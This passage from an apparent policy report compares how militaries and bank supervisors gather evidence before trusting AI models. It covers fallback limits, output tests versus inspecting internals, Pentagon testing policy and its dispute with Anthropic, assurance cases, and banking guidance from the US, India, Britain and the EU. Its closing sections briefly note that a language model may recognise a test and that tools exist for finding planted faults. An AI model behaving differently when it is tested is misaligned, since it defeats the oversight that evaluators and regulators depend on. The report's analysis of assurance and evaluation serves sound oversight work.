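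A model that fails every day could still lose £250 million in a year of 250 trading days, so the bank also needs a rule for withdrawing a model that keeps reaching its limit. The value of L is uncertain because prices can jump before the bank closes its positions, and because switching off a model that hedges other trades leaves the bank exposed to losses on those trades. The bank must also test the cut-off, because the bound holds only if the cut-off works.

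### Where no safe fallback exists

A radar target recogniser has no equivalent of pulling up that engineers could verify as safe in every case. Holding fire protects the people near the vehicle but leaves the crew in danger if the vehicle is a missile launcher. Engineers also cannot catch wrong labels with a simple monitor, like one that checks height against a known safe range, because checking a label requires another way to recognise the vehicle.

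*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the fallback design from control to perception. This is more promising for avoiding obstacles than for targeting, which requires identifying the object, because simple software can treat anything solid as a hazard.

Fixed limits can still restrict the harm from a wrong identification. Software can block any target outside a set area or on a no-strike list, or require a new review after a certain number of strikes. These rules depend on accurate data. A no-strike list compiled from the outdated maps in the Minab case would not have included the school.

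Lenders have a milder version of the same problem. Capping the size of each loan limits the bank's loss when a borrower defaults, but refusing every applicant the model is uncertain about would harm those who would have repaid.

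## What defence and banking authorities accept as evidence

Armed forces and bank supervisors decide how much evidence to demand before a model goes into use, and both rely mainly on output tests, documents and human oversight. None of the main texts in either field explicitly requires anyone to examine a network's activations. Most of the banking texts are guidance, not law.

### Fast adoption at the Pentagon

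The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. The memorandum orders officials to give troops the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Kane and Chaudhry explain that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements not written into law. GAO reports that the strategy also directs the Department to measure how new AI affects its missions. None of these provisions sets a maximum failure rate. A tool could help staff process more targets a day while also increasing the share that are wrong.

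In May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that after the Iran campaign the question was "not whether it works, but rather how it can be scaled". Combat could provide strong evidence because the conditions are real, but only if someone checks the results. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes over 38 days. If investigators examined a random sample of 299 and found no wrong targets, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 of all the strikes had a wrong target. That figure would cover the whole process, including human review, not just the models.

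The Pentagon has also looked for better tests. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, was seeking proposals for a testing system called Mystic Depot. Its central part is a "harness", software that connects to any supplier's model, runs the tests and reports the results in a standard form. Michael Peck reports in Military Times that the harness must compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, simulate damaged networks, and launch automated attacks on the models. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), suppliers must also propose ways to build benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. These benchmarks must be hard to game and able to distinguish between levels of performance.

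These requirements address several of the faults that spoiled public benchmarks. The requirement that the harness give no supplier or type of model an advantage also favours output tests, because testers can put the same question to every model but have to fit a probe to each one separately.

The main text for weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and new tests if machine learning changes how the system operates. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also calls for technology and data that the relevant staff can audit and explain, but does not name a method. It generally does not cover a language model that only proposes targets for people to approve, because the model is not itself a weapon system.

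The definition of an autonomous weapon therefore decides which systems get the strictest review, but nobody can agree on it, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 requirements may already have changed.

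The same memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum assigns no office or money to this work and repeats the one-month target for new models. They argue that rushed testing also defeats the purpose of rapid adoption, because troops learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and stop using it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the House and Senate committee versions of the defence bill for fiscal 2026 both called for teams to oversee and assess models.

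In its October report, GAO examined Responsible AI, the Department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In 2022 the Department divided this work into 64 lines of effort and left the military services and agencies to carry them out. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the chief digital and AI officer address the workforce needs and define roles and a meeting schedule for the forum that resolves Responsible AI issues. The recommendations are not binding and concern the Department's organisation more than the evidence for any particular model.

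The Pentagon relies heavily on human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes an official as saying that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But it also reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Suppose a model proposes a wrong target once in 100 uses. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of these errors before approving a strike, the rate falls to 1 in 1,000. If they only monitor the system and catch half, the rate is 1 in 200, and the model would have to make a fifth as many errors to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

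### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed, partly over reliability, about the company's limits on the use of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that leading models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. GAO reports that under the January strategy, Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

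The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should judge the evidence than about the evidence itself. A supplier can inspect its model and knows how it behaves across many uses, but it may not see the classified missions. The Pentagon sees the missions but may not have access to the model's weights. Neither side's statement gave a failure rate that outsiders could check. On 1 May, after the dispute, the Pentagon had eight companies authorised to supply leading models to its most highly classified networks, up from one. Kane and Chaudhry write that its capacity to evaluate the models did not grow to match.

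### The British approach and the assurance case

In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that puts five ethical principles into practice. One requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Another requires the people responsible for a system to have an appropriate understanding of it and its outputs. Project teams choose the methods, so they could meet the second requirement with training and documents, without using a probe or causal tracing.

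The Ministry has long required safety cases for its equipment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and an assurance case is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The developer starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that must all be true, and attaches evidence to each. For a radar recogniser, the main claim might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 identifications will be wrong over open grassland in summer:

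| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser fails less than once in 1,000 test cases | 2,995 trials without a failure | Trials from the same flight share one weakness |
| The test cases resemble those in use | Records of terrain, season and sensor, and attributions that give the ground little credit | A new sensor or landscape |
| Testers judged the answers correctly | Inspection of the vehicles on the ground | Decoys that also deceived the testers |
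| Troops use the version that passed | Software records | Retraining after the tests |

Laying out the argument this way shows where each kind of evidence belongs. Attribution can help show that the recogniser does not depend on a background that will change, but it cannot establish a failure rate. The layout also shows how doubts add up. If an assessor gives each of the four claims a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 per cent. To keep that chance within 5 per cent, the assessor would need to reduce the average doubt per claim to 1.25 per cent.

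An assurance case can also use two pieces of evidence to support the same claim. Prior confidence in a model can reduce the number of failure-free trials needed, and the assurance case is the natural place to justify that confidence. If the developer bases it on evidence from inside the model, such as probe results, the case should include data on how well such evidence predicted failures in similar models.

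An assurance case can be well organised and still wrong, because its authors want to show that the system is acceptable. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer should therefore look for evidence against each claim, as in the last column of the table.

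### American bank supervisors

Banks validate, approve and monitor the models they rely on through a process called model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes what American regulators regard as sound practice. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued it on 17 April to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

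The guidance divides validation into three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example through back-tests. In ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the regulators suggest that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical.

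A bank can validate a neural credit scorer by comparing it with a gradient-boosting model, without explaining how the scorer works. The comparison would reveal some faults, but not those that both models learned from the same data. If the need is urgent, the bank can also use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a neural network that scores a loan application, but not a language model that reads the same application and recommends a decision. The bank's general risk controls should cover both.

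The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the same guidance for the national banks it supervises in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the issues themselves, especially those about agentic AI.

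The OCC partly addressed this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) identifies it as Bulletin 2026-54 and explains that "Super Intelligence" is the government's new term for AI. Examiners can assign each use to one of four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that determine the tier, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how explainable it is. A simple program that can move customers' money may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

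Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the evidence examiners may look for, including deliberate attacks on the system, tests in which a language model judges the outputs, and independent audits. The framework also mentions limits on transaction rates, circuit breakers and tested fallback procedures, which would restrict the damage from failures that testing missed.

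The OCC also recognises that validating a model once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier keeps changing it. The OCC therefore encourages tests that account for changing behaviour and for different answers to similar prompts, according to the National Law Review (2026). It warns that a human reviewer needs enough expertise, information and time to reject an output, and that clicking a button to approve it may not count as meaningful oversight. The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Steptoe notes that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued a similar framework for state examiners in September.

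### When the supplier keeps its model closed

The Reserve Bank of India deals more directly with models that a bank cannot inspect. Its final guidance, issued on 3 December 2026, allows alternative tests when a bank lacks access to a model's design or training data. Business Standard (2026) lists three: tests against set benchmarks, back-tests, and checks that outputs are stable and robust. The weaknesses of benchmarks and back-tests described earlier apply here too. A stability check can show that similar applicants receive similar scores, but a model that consistently overestimates the risk of lending to one group would also pass.

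The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (June 2026) was stricter. It called for independent validation of every supplier's model, whatever certificates the supplier provided, and told banks to secure audit rights and enough technical documentation for this validation. Banks were to set thresholds for explainability, with higher ones for important decisions, and compensate for unexplained models with more testing, monitoring or restrictions on use. The draft also required them to ensure that models did not rely on spurious correlations, which ordinary test scores would not have been enough to establish.

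The final text gives banks more freedom. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that banks can adjust their checks and contracts when a supplier withholds information, and that the Reserve Bank sets no deadline for applying the guidance. A bank must still identify the risks of missing information, take steps to reduce them, and answer for the results. These duties give the bank a reason to be careful, but it still has to work without the missing information.

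In Britain, the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Bank of England expects them to have models independently validated, to consider explainability when they judge how complex a model is, and to hold suppliers' models to the same standards as their own. The statement's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so unlike the American guidance, it can cover a language model.

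*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors worldwide, notes that explanation methods such as SHAP can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that when no adequate explanation is available, supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks in other ways. It suggests being more restrictive about models that determine a bank's capital. In consumer credit, accepting a less explainable model may bring little benefit, since the readable model described earlier predicted default about as well as a more complex one.

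### Legal duties to people who apply for credit

US law comes closer to requiring an account of what happened inside the model. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. These must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, so telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. The lender does not have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

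The official commentary on the regulation accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Consider an invented case with two factors:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
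| Income | 20 points | 32 points | 26 points |
| Length of credit history | 15 points | 24 points | 25 points |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 12 points short on income and 9 on credit history, so income is the main reason for the rejection. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 6 and 10 points, so credit history is the main reason. The law allows the lender to use either baseline, even though the two can give different answers. The choice of baseline can also change the answer with Shapley values.

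In a points table or an explainable boosting machine, each factor has its own score. A neural network has no such scores, so the lender needs an attribution method to estimate how much each factor contributed. Since explanations can differ between equally accurate networks, the reasons in a refusal letter may depend partly on the random numbers used in training. An applicant who corrects the factor named in the letter could then find that it made little difference.

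Regulation B also sets a legal standard of evidence for scoring systems that use an applicant's age. The lender must derive the system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. Even then, the system may not count old age against an applicant. A lender can meet these requirements, which mainly concern data and results, without inspecting the model's activations.

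Fair-lending law forbids lenders to treat applicants worse because of traits such as race or sex, and a paired test can help detect such treatment. Regulators have also long applied a second standard, disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group without adequate business justification. Evaluators look for disparate impact by comparing results across groups.

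An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority. The OCC stopped examining banks for it that July, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November to remove it from Regulation B. However, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. A lender that now runs only paired tests could miss unequal results between groups.

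The European Union's AI Act classes models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, though not those that detect fraud. Suppliers will have to document these models, state their accuracy, make them robust, and design them so that lenders can interpret the outputs. They will generally assess their own compliance. An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A supervising authority can demand a model's source code only if documents and tests have not settled whether the model complies. The code would reveal little about a neural network without the weights. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

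### How the two fields compare

The main texts differ more in their legal force than in how much they require anyone to know about a model's internals:

| Text | Requirement to look inside | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US military AI strategy (2026) | No specific requirement | Binds the Department's staff |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology | Binds the Department's staff |
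| JSP 936 | Responsible people must understand the system | Binds the Ministry, and suppliers through contracts |
| SR 26-2 | Interpretability measures are one option | Unenforceable guidance |
| OCC framework | Explainability affects the risk tier | Resource for examiners |
| Reserve Bank of India (final) | Other tests allowed if access is limited | Guidance with no deadline |
| SS1/23 | Explainability affects the complexity rating | Supervisory expectations |
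| Regulation B | Reasons must match the factors used | Law |
| EU AI Act | Documents first, source code as a last resort | Law, with credit duties delayed |

Banks and militaries both buy models that they cannot fully inspect. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a bank may not receive a supplier's code, data or methods. The OCC also warns about suppliers that build their products on another company's model, which can leave a bank dependent on a company it has no contract with. The Pentagon is a larger customer than any single bank and could bargain harder for access, but in its January strategy it used that power to demand models without usage limits.

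Banks can learn from outcomes more easily than armed forces can, so outcomes analysis works for many of the models that SR 26-2 covers. An armed force may never learn whether a strike hit the right target, so it needs stronger evidence before deployment. The 30-day target makes that evidence harder to collect. A bank that uses a language model to write credit reports has a similar problem, because later repayments do not show whether each statement in a report was correct.

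Banks also have outside supervisors, but these mostly examine the bank's own validation. SR 26-2 expects validators to be independent enough to remain objective, but it puts more weight on the rigour of their review than on where they sit in the organisation. At the Pentagon, the same office promotes AI and oversees its responsible use. GAO reports that one of the office's divisions was tasked with speeding up adoption through rigorous testing and reducing policy barriers. The office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Department placed it under its research chief. The Pentagon also has an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's staff by about half in May 2025.

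### Why authorities accept output tests, and the objections

Supplier secrecy is the most practical reason to accept output tests without requiring inspection. If the Reserve Bank of India required banks to inspect every model, they would have to give up many products whose suppliers refuse access. Small lenders would suffer most, since they have little bargaining power and few specialists. Output tests are also cheaper, and they directly measure how often the model goes wrong.

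Methods for inspecting a model's internals are also too immature to support a general rule. A regulator that required a probe or a circuit analysis would have to specify how accurate it must be, and researchers have not agreed on a standard. Banks might produce an impressive explanation just to satisfy the rule. The large trial of tools for finding planted faults supports the regulators' caution, because the best tools did not read the model's activations.

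The main objection is that authorities accept output tests even where those tests are weakest. A language model may recognise a test, a supplier may change the model afterwards, and no practical number of trials can establish a very low failure rate. A supplier that can sell its model with output tests alone has little commercial reason to allow further scrutiny. India's June draft addressed this with an instruction that banks limit their use of an AI model when its supplier disclosed too little. A lender could, for example, use such a model to sort documents but not to refuse loans.

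Customers can also negotiate for access that doesn't include the model's weights. The OCC wants examiners to consider whether a bank has enough rights to monitor, test, restrict or stop using a supplier's system, and whether the supplier must announce important changes in advance. A contract could add the right to keep using a tested version until the new one has passed testing. It could also let evaluators write the opening words of a model's reply or retrain a copy on a few examples, two of the techniques that helped to expose planted faults. The supplier could provide all of this on its own servers without handing over the model.
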